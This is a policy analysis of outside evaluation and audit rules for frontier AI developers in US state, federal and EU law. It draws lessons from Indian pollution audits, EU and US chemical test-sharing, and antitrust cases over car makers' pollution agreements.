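|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Check compliance | Redacted report, including methods |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Assess risks if hired | No audit results; yearly summary of methods sent to Legislature |
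| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Check compliance if hired | No audit results; auditor's procedures |
| EU Article 55 and code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Test models | Summary where necessary |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Developers above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years | Check compliance with framework | Redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years | Judge adequacy of safeguards | Redacted report |

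These rules are a disappointing source of public goods. They would reveal a good deal about whether developers keep their promises, which is useful to customers and legislators. But an evaluator would rarely get the questions or software needed to rerun a rival's test. A legislature could fix this cheaply by requiring evaluators to deposit reusable methods with a public body, which would publish those that are safe to release and share the rest only with other approved evaluators. The legislature would probably have to pay for the methods to avoid the free-rider problem.

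### Voluntary evaluators and the White House accord

Developers have promised some outside evaluation without waiting for these laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, described earlier, shows what embedded evaluation can involve.

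An embedded evaluator can see a problem before the company decides to release a model, whereas an annual auditor may find it ten months afterwards. Embedded evaluators can also notice things that nobody thought to report. However, evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to see its decisions as the staff do. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR, and no law would require it to invite another evaluator.

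Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture have also announced that each will commit at least $1 billion to a joint programme. A business relationship of that size would make Accenture a poor choice to audit Anthropic. The Illinois law might not forbid such an audit, because it bans a "financial interest in the other party" without specifying whether a joint commercial programme counts. The FRONTIER Act would be stricter for the largest developers, whose verifiers would have to show independence from the whole AI industry.

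On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It has deadlines in December, so there is almost no record yet of whether the companies keep to it. They would face no legal penalty for breaking it.

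The accord is broader than the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic because it includes Meta and xAI. But a company can keep a promise to have an auditor by choosing an undemanding one.

### When the developer pays its evaluator

All the American rules that let developers pay their auditors include measures to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor also wants to be hired again. If an audit pays $5 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for ten years, an unwelcome finding could cost it up to $45 million in later fees.

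To discourage lenient verification, the FRONTIER Act would require the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the verifier a good reason to report real dangers, but also a reason to list every danger it can think of. The threat of revocation is weaker for rare catastrophes, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for many years before anything went wrong. The bill would also protect the verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could prove wilful misconduct.

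The best evidence on this conflict comes from factory pollution in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required certain plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested what would happen if plants didn't choose or pay their auditors.

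The experiment included 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff from outside the audit firms repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

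Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (small particles of soot and dust). The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers to keep clients out of trouble.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varied between plants), mainly because the worst polluters improved. This average reduction is moderate, but it is impressive because the experiment changed the auditors' incentives without changing the pollution limits.

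The researchers also compared the reports of auditors who worked under both systems. The same auditors reported more honestly when the plant didn't choose and pay them, so the problem wasn't simply incompetence. But the new system introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A legislature that copied only one of these changes might get a much smaller effect.

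Someone can check a pollution audit by putting a second probe in the chimney and comparing the numbers. An AI audit can be harder to check, because two competent auditors can disagree about whether a developer followed a vaguely written framework. Repeat checks would work better for tests of models, since a second evaluator could rerun a sample of the tests on the same version of a model and find out whether the first had reported the scores correctly.

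Random assignment would also be harder with six developers and a handful of evaluators than with hundreds of plants. An evaluator might specialise in biology or cybersecurity, so assigning it to the wrong job would waste its expertise. If it expected to be assigned to each developer every few years, it might still want to avoid a reputation for being difficult. That incentive would be weaker than under direct hiring, because no single developer could switch to another evaluator.

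Central payment looks practical even for a small industry. If six developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, a pool would need $30 million a year. Illinois will already bill each large developer for a share of its administrative costs, so it could add the cost of audits to that bill and let the agency choose the auditors. This would separate paying for an audit from choosing the auditor, which are now bundled. The agency would also deal directly with the auditors, making it easier to require common tests and publish their methods.

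Developers could object that a state agency might choose evaluators badly or hire people who would mishandle secrets. Licensing evaluators would address part of this objection. A developer could also have a limited right to reject evaluators with a real conflict of interest, as long as it couldn't keep rejecting them until it got the one it wanted.

### Fixed costs and revenue thresholds

An audit costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, since both have to explain their models, organise records and give auditors access. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of annual revenue for a developer just above the Illinois threshold and 0.025% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The smaller developer's share is 40 times as large, but paying 1% is unlikely to drive it out of the market.

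The FRONTIER Act could reach companies with much less revenue. It would cover a company with $51 million in revenue over three years only if the company had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that period, or about $333 million a year. A $5 million audit would add 1.5% to that annual spending, though it would take almost 30% of the company's average annual revenue of $17 million. For a company that relies on investors' money, the increase in spending is a better guide to whether it can afford the audit.

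Republican congressman Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, says it covers only the "handful" of companies developing the most powerful models and not start-ups (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The thresholds largely support this claim, although a heavily funded start-up could pass the lower one before it had a profitable product.

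High thresholds can also leave out dangerous models. If better methods let someone train one for $200 million, the FRONTIER Act might not apply at either level. The department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to include that developer. The EU's computing threshold could cover a developer with no revenue, but it would also miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power.

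Repeated audits could burden a developer more than any single audit. If ten states each required a separate $5 million audit, a developer just above the Illinois threshold would spend 10% of its revenue on them. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept work done for similar requirements where practical. Illinois will let a developer comply by following a federal law that the state's agency has designated, if that law's audit and incident-reporting rules are at least equivalent. Accepting one good report in many places would cut costs without reducing what evaluators learn.

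### Too few evaluators

A shortage of qualified evaluators may limit outside evaluation more than a shortage of money. An evaluator has to understand frontier models and be independent of the companies that build them, but those companies employ many of the people with the right experience. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of independence from the whole industry is stricter than the Illinois rule, so it would probably leave fewer candidates.

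The Act's sponsors seem to have expected a shortage of verifiers. The duty on the largest developers would begin no earlier than one year after the department first licensed a verifier with capacity to take on the work, so it would never start if no organisation qualified. If only one did, several developers might have to compete for its time, and the richest could outbid the others. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many verifiers there were and what kept other organisations from becoming verifiers.

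A shortage of evaluators would do the most damage under a law that banned releasing a model until an evaluator had approved it. An established developer could keep selling its older models while it waited, but an entrant might have nothing else to sell. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring an annual audit instead of approval before each release, but the audit may come too late to prevent the release of an unsafe model.

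Fathom welcomes the FRONTIER Act because it would create a competitive market of verifiers. More verifiers would lower prices and reduce waiting times. But if developers choose among them, verifiers can also compete by being lenient, as the pollution auditors apparently did in Gujarat. Competition seems more likely to improve quality when an agency chooses the verifier and can compare verifiers' past findings.

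### Do large developers want these laws to keep rivals out?

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

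The exemption is a good answer for ordinary start-ups. The customer argument is weaker, because Anthropic could want many start-ups that buy from it to build apps on Claude and few that take its sales by training rival models. Still, an audit would be an odd way to hold back a rival that can already afford to train frontier models.

Large developers have more to gain from replacing many state laws with one federal law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the bill would override new state laws on third-party audits. A single rule would also save smaller covered developers money, but it could stop a state from trying a stricter system, such as one that assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. No American law has tried that system for AI. Congress could keep the option open by setting the standards itself and letting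 states choose and pay the evaluators.

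## Chemical safety tests with shared results and split costs

The AI evaluation laws leave each developer to pay for its own tests, even when its rivals need much the same ones. By contrast, companies that make or import the same chemical in the European Union must register it together, share safety tests and split the cost. American pesticide law also lets a company rely on a rival's tests if it offers to pay.

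### Registering a chemical in the EU

The EU's chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), requires any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply information about its hazards. Larger volumes require more tests. The duty began in June 2008, and companies had until May 2018 to register the last of the chemicals already on the market.

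A newcomer first asks ECHA whether anyone has registered the substance. If another company registered it within the past 12 years, ECHA gives the newcomer that company's name and contact details. The companies then check that their products are the same substance, which may mean exchanging details of impurities or manufacturing steps. A company that wants to hide its plans from competitors can negotiate through a representative.

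One company, the lead registrant, files the shared tests for the whole group. REACH's only rule for choosing the lead is that the others must agree. The role brings no privileges, according to ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022).

The newcomer must ask for existing tests on vertebrate animals instead of repeating them, and it may ask for other tests too. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the text of REACH, requires both sides to make every effort to agree on a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way to share the costs. If they fail, the newcomer can go to ECHA, which can let it use the tests without the owner's consent once the newcomer has paid a share of the cost. The owner therefore has a right to payment, but it can demand at most an extra four-month wait before the newcomer starts production or imports.

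ECHA can also order new tests on a substance that companies have already registered. The companies then have 90 days to agree on who will do the tests, and if they don't, ECHA chooses. The chosen company gives the others the full report, and they pay their share of the cost. The same procedure would end the standoff in the three-developer example, where each developer waits for another to start.

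### What the payment covers

The owner of a test may recover its costs but not make a profit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) requires itemised costs for every study and for the group's administration. A company pays only for the information it needs for its own registration. ECHA recommends paying only for reliable studies, so an owner usually gets nothing for an unreliable one.

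In one of ECHA's invented examples, seven companies need a study worth €210,000 that one of them already owns. Each company's share is €30,000, so the owner collects €180,000 from the other six. Seven separate studies would cost €1.47 million.

Companies that register later also pay, and the earlier ones get some of their money back. In another of ECHA's examples, 20 companies pay €50,000 each for a €1 million set of tests. Five latecomers then add €175,000. The group spends €80,000 of this on further tests, keeps €10,000 for future updates and refunds the other €85,000. AI test collections such as Inspect Evals could use a similar rule so that new users help pay for repairs.

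Twelve years after a company submits a study, others can use it for free to register the same substance. Until then it is a club good, although its owner can't turn away a company that pays. ECHA publishes some of the information it receives, but companies can ask it to withhold details whose publication would harm them commercially. A newcomer may buy only the right to refer to a study, without getting the full report.

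### Equal shares or shares by sales

Suppose three companies sell the same chemical for €2,000 a tonne and all need a test that costs €300,000. Two established companies each sell 4,900 tonnes a year, and an entrant sells 200.

| | Annual revenue | Equal share | Share by sales volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each established company | €9.8 million | €100,000 (1.0% of revenue) | €147,000 (1.5%) |
| Entrant | €400,000 | €100,000 (25%) | €6,000 (1.5%) |

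The equal share might not keep the entrant out, because the entrant can use the test for years. Spread over ten years, the share would cost the entrant €50 a tonne, compared with about €2 for an established company. But the entrant has to pay before it can sell anything, and it loses the money if the business fails.

The established companies would prefer equal shares. If each had already paid €150,000, each would get back €50,000 if the entrant paid an equal share, but only €3,000 if the entrant paid by volume. They also have the stronger negotiating position, because the 2016 regulation imposes equal shares when companies can't agree on a formula.

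Small companies are protected mainly by paying only for the tests they need. In another of ECHA's invented examples, access costs €251,300 for a company above 1,000 tonnes a year and €10,550 for one at or below 100 tonnes. The lower price helps a great deal, but a company selling 10 tonnes would still pay €1,055 a tonne, while one selling 10,000 tonnes would pay about €25 a tonne.

Splitting costs by volume has drawbacks too. If the companies set the shares once, the entrant could pay €6,000 and then expand without paying more. If they recalculate the shares every year, the charge works like a tax on each tonne sold, which gives companies a reason to raise prices. An equal one-off payment doesn't have this effect.

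Companies would also need each other's sales figures, which competition law discourages them from exchanging. ECHA suggests hiring an independent trustee to collect the figures and send each company only its own bill. This works less well with two companies, because each can calculate the other's sales from its own bill, its own sales and the total cost.

### How well sharing has worked

Companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations by the end of the transition period, according to The Rose Sheet's *EC Adopts Reg Clarifying REACH Joint Submission, Data-Sharing Duties* (2016). Companies clearly used the system, but the number of registrations doesn't show how many duplicate tests the system prevented, because without it some companies would have relied on published studies or stopped selling the chemical instead of repeating a test.

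The European Commission concluded that data sharing had fallen short of expectations at the 2010 and 2013 registration deadlines, and that small and medium-sized companies had suffered most. It didn't quantify the harm. Lexgo's *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions* lists the most frequent complaints in the first 25 REACH disputes, including unexplained costs, prices that weren't adjusted for a company's volume, and unjustified yearly increases.

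The 2016 regulation required itemised costs to directly address the first complaint. Slow negotiation has been more prominent in recent cases. From February 2022 to January 2024, ECHA listed 15 dispute decisions, and 14 favoured the company seeking access. Seven of the 15 involved delays or unanswered messages. Delay can be as useful to an established company as a high price, because a newcomer can't sell the chemical until it has registered.

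ECHA never gave nine of the 14 successful claimants final permission to use the data, because they either withdrew the dispute or didn't prove that they had paid their share. Some may have reached a private deal after ECHA sided with them, while others may have been unable to afford the data. The high success rate may reflect which companies complain, since a small company with a weak case or no lawyer may pay instead. In 2018, one company lost because ECHA decided it hadn't tried hard enough to reach an agreement first.

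Appeals can take a long time. ECHA decided a cost-sharing dispute involving the chemical company Oxiteno in July 2018. The appeal ruling, *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2020), came 26 months later.

Sharing also spreads mistakes, because a poor or missing study affects every registration that relies on it. ECHA is still ordering companies to do more tests, and some of the requests it issued in 2025 have deadlines as late as February 2030, almost 12 years after the transition period ended, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025*. These requests cover only substances that ECHA evaluated, so they don't show how common gaps are. But they suggest that splitting costs is not enough to make companies produce good data, since a group can still save money by leaving out an expensive test if no one checks.

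### Paying for a rival's pesticide tests

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires companies to register a pesticide before selling it in the US. To register it, they submit tests of its effects on health and the environment to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 1972 the law has let the EPA use one company's tests to assess another company's similar product if the second company offers to pay the first.

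The 1972 version barred the EPA from using trade secret data without the owner's consent, but did not define "trade secret." The agency thought the term meant mainly formulas and manufacturing processes. Pesticide companies sued, and several courts held that it could also include health and safety tests, which blocked much of the sharing Congress had wanted. AI laws that let developers or evaluators redact trade secrets without defining them could have the same problem.

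Under the 1978 amendments to FIFRA, the US pesticide law, a company that tests a new active ingredient gets ten years of exclusive use of its data. For other data, rivals must offer compensation if they rely on it within 15 years of its submission. If the companies can't agree on a price, either can start binding arbitration, and a data owner that refuses to take part loses its claim to payment.

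Exclusive use gives companies a stronger incentive to do new research than REACH does, because they can earn more than the cost of the tests. But it also delays competition or leads rivals to repeat the work. The incentive matters because pesticide development is slow and usually fails. According to the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), developing a pesticide typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years. Monsanto marketed only one of every 10,000 chemicals it tested, which was about twice the industry's average success rate. It had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted under FIFRA.

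The 1978 amendments also let members of the public request health and safety data, even if it contains trade secrets. The EPA generally can't reveal manufacturing processes, and it can't give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. A similar rule for AI could let independent researchers see a developer's tests without giving the results to foreign competitors, although researchers might still leak them.

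### Trade secrets and arbitration in court

Monsanto argued that the EPA was taking its property without compensation by using its data to register rivals' products. A federal trial court agreed that the law gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense" and blocked it. The Supreme Court lifted that block in 1984. It accepted that trade secrets can be property, but held that the government had taken Monsanto's trade secrets only if the government had defeated the company's reasonable expectations.

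Those expectations depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. Before October 1972 the law did not guarantee secrecy, so using data submitted then was not a taking. From then until September 1978 the law guaranteed protection for trade secrets, so using data from that period might be a taking if arbitration didn't provide enough money. After that, Monsanto knew the new terms when it submitted data in return for permission to sell pesticides, so using that data was not a taking.

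Monsanto also argued that the law took its property for the private benefit of its competitors. The Court replied that avoiding costly duplicate research and getting products to consumers sooner were public purposes. If Monsanto did lose property without enough compensation, it could sue the government for money, but it could not stop the programme.

A year later, pesticide companies challenged the arbitration system, arguing that the Constitution required federal judges to decide what rivals owed them. The US Supreme Court ruled against them 9–0 in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Company* (1985). Congress had created the right to compensation as part of a public regulatory scheme, as LexPlug's *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* explains, so it could leave disputes to arbitrators with only limited court review. Karst, in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural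 Products CO. 473 U.S. 568 (1985)*, notes that four justices wrote or joined separate opinions, including one who thought the companies had no standing to sue.

Together, these rulings suggest that Congress could make AI developers share future tests for a fee and send pricing disputes to arbitration. It should announce the terms before developers submit anything, because the government might owe compensation if a regulator promised secrecy and later gave the tests to rivals.

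However, pesticide companies got a government registration in return for their data. American AI developers don't generally need a licence to release a model, so they could argue that they get nothing in return. A law that tied sharing to a licence would fit the Monsanto ruling better, but licensing would be a much larger change than sharing tests.

### Sharing AI tests instead of results

Chemical companies can rely on one test because they sell the same substance. A company may also use tests on a similar substance if it can justify the comparison scientifically, a practice called read-across, but the REACH duty to share doesn't cover those tests.

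Models from different developers are more like different chemicals. A regulator can learn very little about one developer's model from another model's refusal to help with a biological weapon. Further training can also change how a model behaves, so even an old result for the same model may no longer hold. The EU's code of practice allows a limited form of read-across by excusing a developer from outside testing of a model similar to one already evaluated.

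Some results would still be worth sharing. Companies that build products on the same model could split the cost of testing it, although each would have to test its own changes. Developers could also share results from a control group of people working without AI. Suppose three developers each want to know whether their model helps beginners with laboratory work. Three separate trials would need two groups of volunteers each, one with AI and one without, or six in total. A joint trial would need only four groups, one for each model and one without AI.

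For most AI evaluations, the savings would come from sharing the test itself. Chemical companies can already use published test guidelines, and much of their expense comes from running the tests. In AI, writing difficult questions and paying experts to check them may cost far more than running the finished test.

Suppose a test costs $6 million to develop and $100,000 to run on each model. Six developers working separately would spend $36.6 million in total. If they shared the test but each ran it on its own model, they would spend $6.6 million. If only one developer ran the test and the others relied on its result, they would save only another $500,000, and five of the six models would go untested.

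To charge the users of an AI test, a regulator would need a record of who relied on it, like the citations in a chemical registration. An AI law could require developers to name the tests behind each release decision and to pay for any that someone else built. If a test's questions were secret, developers would have to pay an independent body to run it instead of receiving a copy.

The payment rules would also need to change. Suppose a developer tries three test designs at $2 million each and only one works. If it splits the cost of the successful design with five other developers, it recovers about $1.7 million of the $6 million it spent. If they split the cost of all three, it recovers $5 million. ECHA's guidance allows companies to share the cost of a failed study, or to add a premium for the risk of failure if they can justify it. For AI, arbitrators would have to check that a developer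 wasn't charging its rivals for unrelated failures.

Payment periods of 12 or 15 years would be far too long for most AI tests. SWE-Bench Pro lost much of its value within months, so two years might be more sensible. Disputes would also have to end sooner, since a 26-month appeal could outlast the test's usefulness. FIFRA's binding arbitration seems a better model than REACH's appeals.

The law could also give outside evaluators the right to payment. REACH and FIFRA mainly compensate companies that have registered products, but many organisations that build AI tests have no model to sell. Under this rule, an evaluator would earn money from every developer that relied on its test, including developers that had never hired it.

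## Car makers' pollution agreements and competition law

EU chemicals law requires rivals to cooperate on safety tests. American and German car makers chose to cooperate on cleaner exhaust, and the authorities later accused both groups of using that cooperation to hold the technology back. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) generally forbids rivals to agree not to compete. It could block an agreement that would make AI safer, but it could also block one that developers falsely present as a safety measure.

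### The American smog agreement

In the early 1950s, researchers traced much of Los Angeles's smog to cars. American car makers responded with a joint research programme, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution-control devices without charging each other. This looks like a good way to supply a public good, since a device that one company invented could clean the exhaust of every company's cars.

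In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that the companies had agreed not to charge each other for new pollution-control devices, to introduce them on the same date and not to compete for publicity about them. Under those terms, a company that paid to develop a better device would have gained no advantage over its rivals.

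The companies also had reason to fear a breakthrough, because a 1960 California law made pollution controls compulsory on new cars once the state had approved at least two devices. One company's success could therefore impose costs on them all. In 1964 the companies told the state that exhaust controls would not be ready before the 1967 models. That June, California approved four devices from outside firms, which made controls compulsory on the 1966 models, and the car makers met that deadline with their own systems. This is good evidence that they could have moved faster, but weaker evidence that a pact caused the delay, since each company had its own reasons to be slow.

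The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided the question. The consent decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution-control devices and from exchanging confidential applied research on those devices. They also had to license the shared patents free of charge to anyone who asked. They could still exchange basic research on how vehicle emissions form and affect the air.

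### The German diesel agreement

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for forming a cartel with Daimler to restrict technical development. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel for restricting technical development without also fixing prices or dividing markets. The case is separate from Volkswagen's use of software to cheat in emissions tests.

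The companies' diesel cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to help turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but drivers then have to refill more often unless the car has a bigger tank, which costs money and takes up space. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and the distance between refills, and shared their estimates of AdBlue consumption. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean their exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

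An example with invented numbers shows why this was attractive. Suppose each of three car makers can spend €30 million on a cleaner system. A company that does so alone wins customers worth €50 million in profit from the other two, so all three do it. None of them then gains customers, and each is €30 million worse off, while the public gets cleaner air. If they agree not to exceed the legal minimum, the companies save €90 million in total, but the public loses the cleaner air. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model would have a similar reason to collude.

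An agreement can also protect companies from their regulator. Officials may question a car's small tank if other cars have bigger ones, but if every car has a small tank, it looks like the best engineers can do. AI developers that privately agreed on which safety tests were "feasible" could mislead a legislature in the same way.

The Commission accepted some of the engineers' joint work. It told the companies that they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop a software platform for controlling the dose. None of this limited how clean a company could make its cars.

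### Laws that protect joint research

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", which means they won't consider the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

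The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Congress passed it for research in 1984 and extended it to production in 1993. If companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a venture agreement, anyone who later wins an antitrust lawsuit over the venture can collect only actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. Suppose the three developers in the earlier worked example set up a venture to share their project and gave this notice, and a court later found that the venture had illegally cost customers $20 million. The developers would owe $20 million plus interest and legal fees, rather than $60 million plus fees.

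The Act doesn't make a harmful venture legal, and it protects only the joint research itself. It generally doesn't cover exchanges of price or cost information that the research doesn't need, or agreements to restrict each company's separate research. Three developers could therefore use it to run a joint laboratory that studies deceptive models, but not to agree to stop work on stronger models. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the Act as only partial protection for companies that want to slow down together.

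EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it allows those whose benefits are large enough and reach consumers. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes the view behind the regulation, that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and every partner must get full access to the results. The leading AI developers could easily exceed 25% between them, depending on how officials defined the market. They would then have to show that their particular agreement deserved an exemption.

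The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more lenient toward agreements on sustainability standards, such as a common limit on pollution. One condition is that every participant stays free to adopt a higher standard. The AdBlue agreement would not have met this condition. It isn't clear that AI safety counts as sustainability, but the same condition would suit an agreement on minimum safety tests.

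### How a legal duty differs from a pact

A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals, even if they all obey it in the same way. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that most of the antitrust problem would disappear if a statute required developers to stop work when a model passed a dangerous level of capability. EU competition law likewise doesn't apply when legislation leaves companies no choice about their conduct, but it does apply when they still have room to compete. The German car makers had that room because emissions law set a minimum standard that they were free to exceed.

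Encouragement from politicians is not enough. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, California senator Scott Wiener, New York Assembly member Alex Bores and Illinois representative Daniel Didech, who wrote their states' frontier AI laws, call for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". Leading developers would negotiate an agreement to pace how fast they develop stronger models until safety research catches up, and third parties would verify that they kept to it. The lawmakers want this immediately, in addition to legislation.

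An American state can protect a private agreement from federal antitrust law only if it clearly authorises the agreement and actively supervises it. A letter from a few legislators does neither, so developers that accepted the invitation would face roughly the same legal risk as developers that had thought of the idea themselves. The joint negotiation would also be evidence of an agreement.

### Which AI safety agreements are risky

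*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, an earlier paper by Felstead, lists several ways developers could work together, including building evaluations, telling each other about accidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety work, setting technical standards and agreeing to pause. Most of these are more like the car makers' work on the filler neck and dosing software than their agreement on tank sizes. A shared test of whether a model deceives its users doesn't stop any developer from testing further, but an agreement not to go beyond that test would be much closer to what Volkswagen and BMW did.

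In both car cases, the car makers allegedly limited the public good itself. AI developers who agreed to a pause would instead limit the product that creates the danger, giving safety research time to catch up. A pause is therefore easier to defend as policy, but harder to defend in an American court, because an agreement to stop developing and releasing products looks like a limit on output.

Felstead doubts that a court would accept safety as a defence. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI might be different, since its worst risks fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys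 general, who can sue even if the federal authorities don't.

The best-developed plan for a pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models. They start again once they have dealt with the danger. The plan has four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure.
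- The developers agree with each other to pause under set conditions.
- Each developer signs up with the same auditor, which tests all their models, and they pause if any model fails.
- The law requires testing and pausing.

Felstead sees little antitrust risk when developers decide separately to pause, and a great deal when they agree to pause together. Using an auditor reduces the risk somewhat, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. The clauses that make an agreement work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed.

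### Amodei's request for antitrust relief

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" AI progress. This was the second step of his plan. The first was embedded evaluators, which each company can accept without consulting its rivals. He acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. According to Holland & Knight, he suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote.

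Amodei said he wanted "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But Holland & Knight report that he also suggested limits on the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A waiver that covered only conversations would not protect an agreement to impose such limits.

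Amodei also wrote that regulating every American frontier developer would be the most effective way to slow down, because it would bind companies that refused to cooperate. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. If Congress set the limits, developers would have much less need for a waiver.

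### What the competition authorities think

For 24 years American companies could consult federal guidelines on working with competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement, and in February 2026 asked for comments on what new guidance should cover. In April the acting head of the department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to new approaches but would crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

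FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded critically to Amodei's idea, though he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, because the combination could protect them from new competitors.

Stanley Woodward, who by then led the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more welcoming and offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. He also said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. As of 17 September, no developer had asked to see him. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reports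 in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Under the 2014 cybersecurity guidance, companies can exchange technical details of attacks and defences as long as they don't discuss prices, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the guidance as a useful model for sharing warnings about AI, but not necessarily for agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The warnings that Frontier Model Forum members already exchange therefore seem fairly safe legally. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that real safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

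OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver for his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He and Amodei may have meant different things, since Lehane was discussing safety work and Amodei wanted to limit progress. However, the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI representatives have also said they talked to Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. Talks about dates or limits would be much riskier than talks about how to stop a jailbreak.

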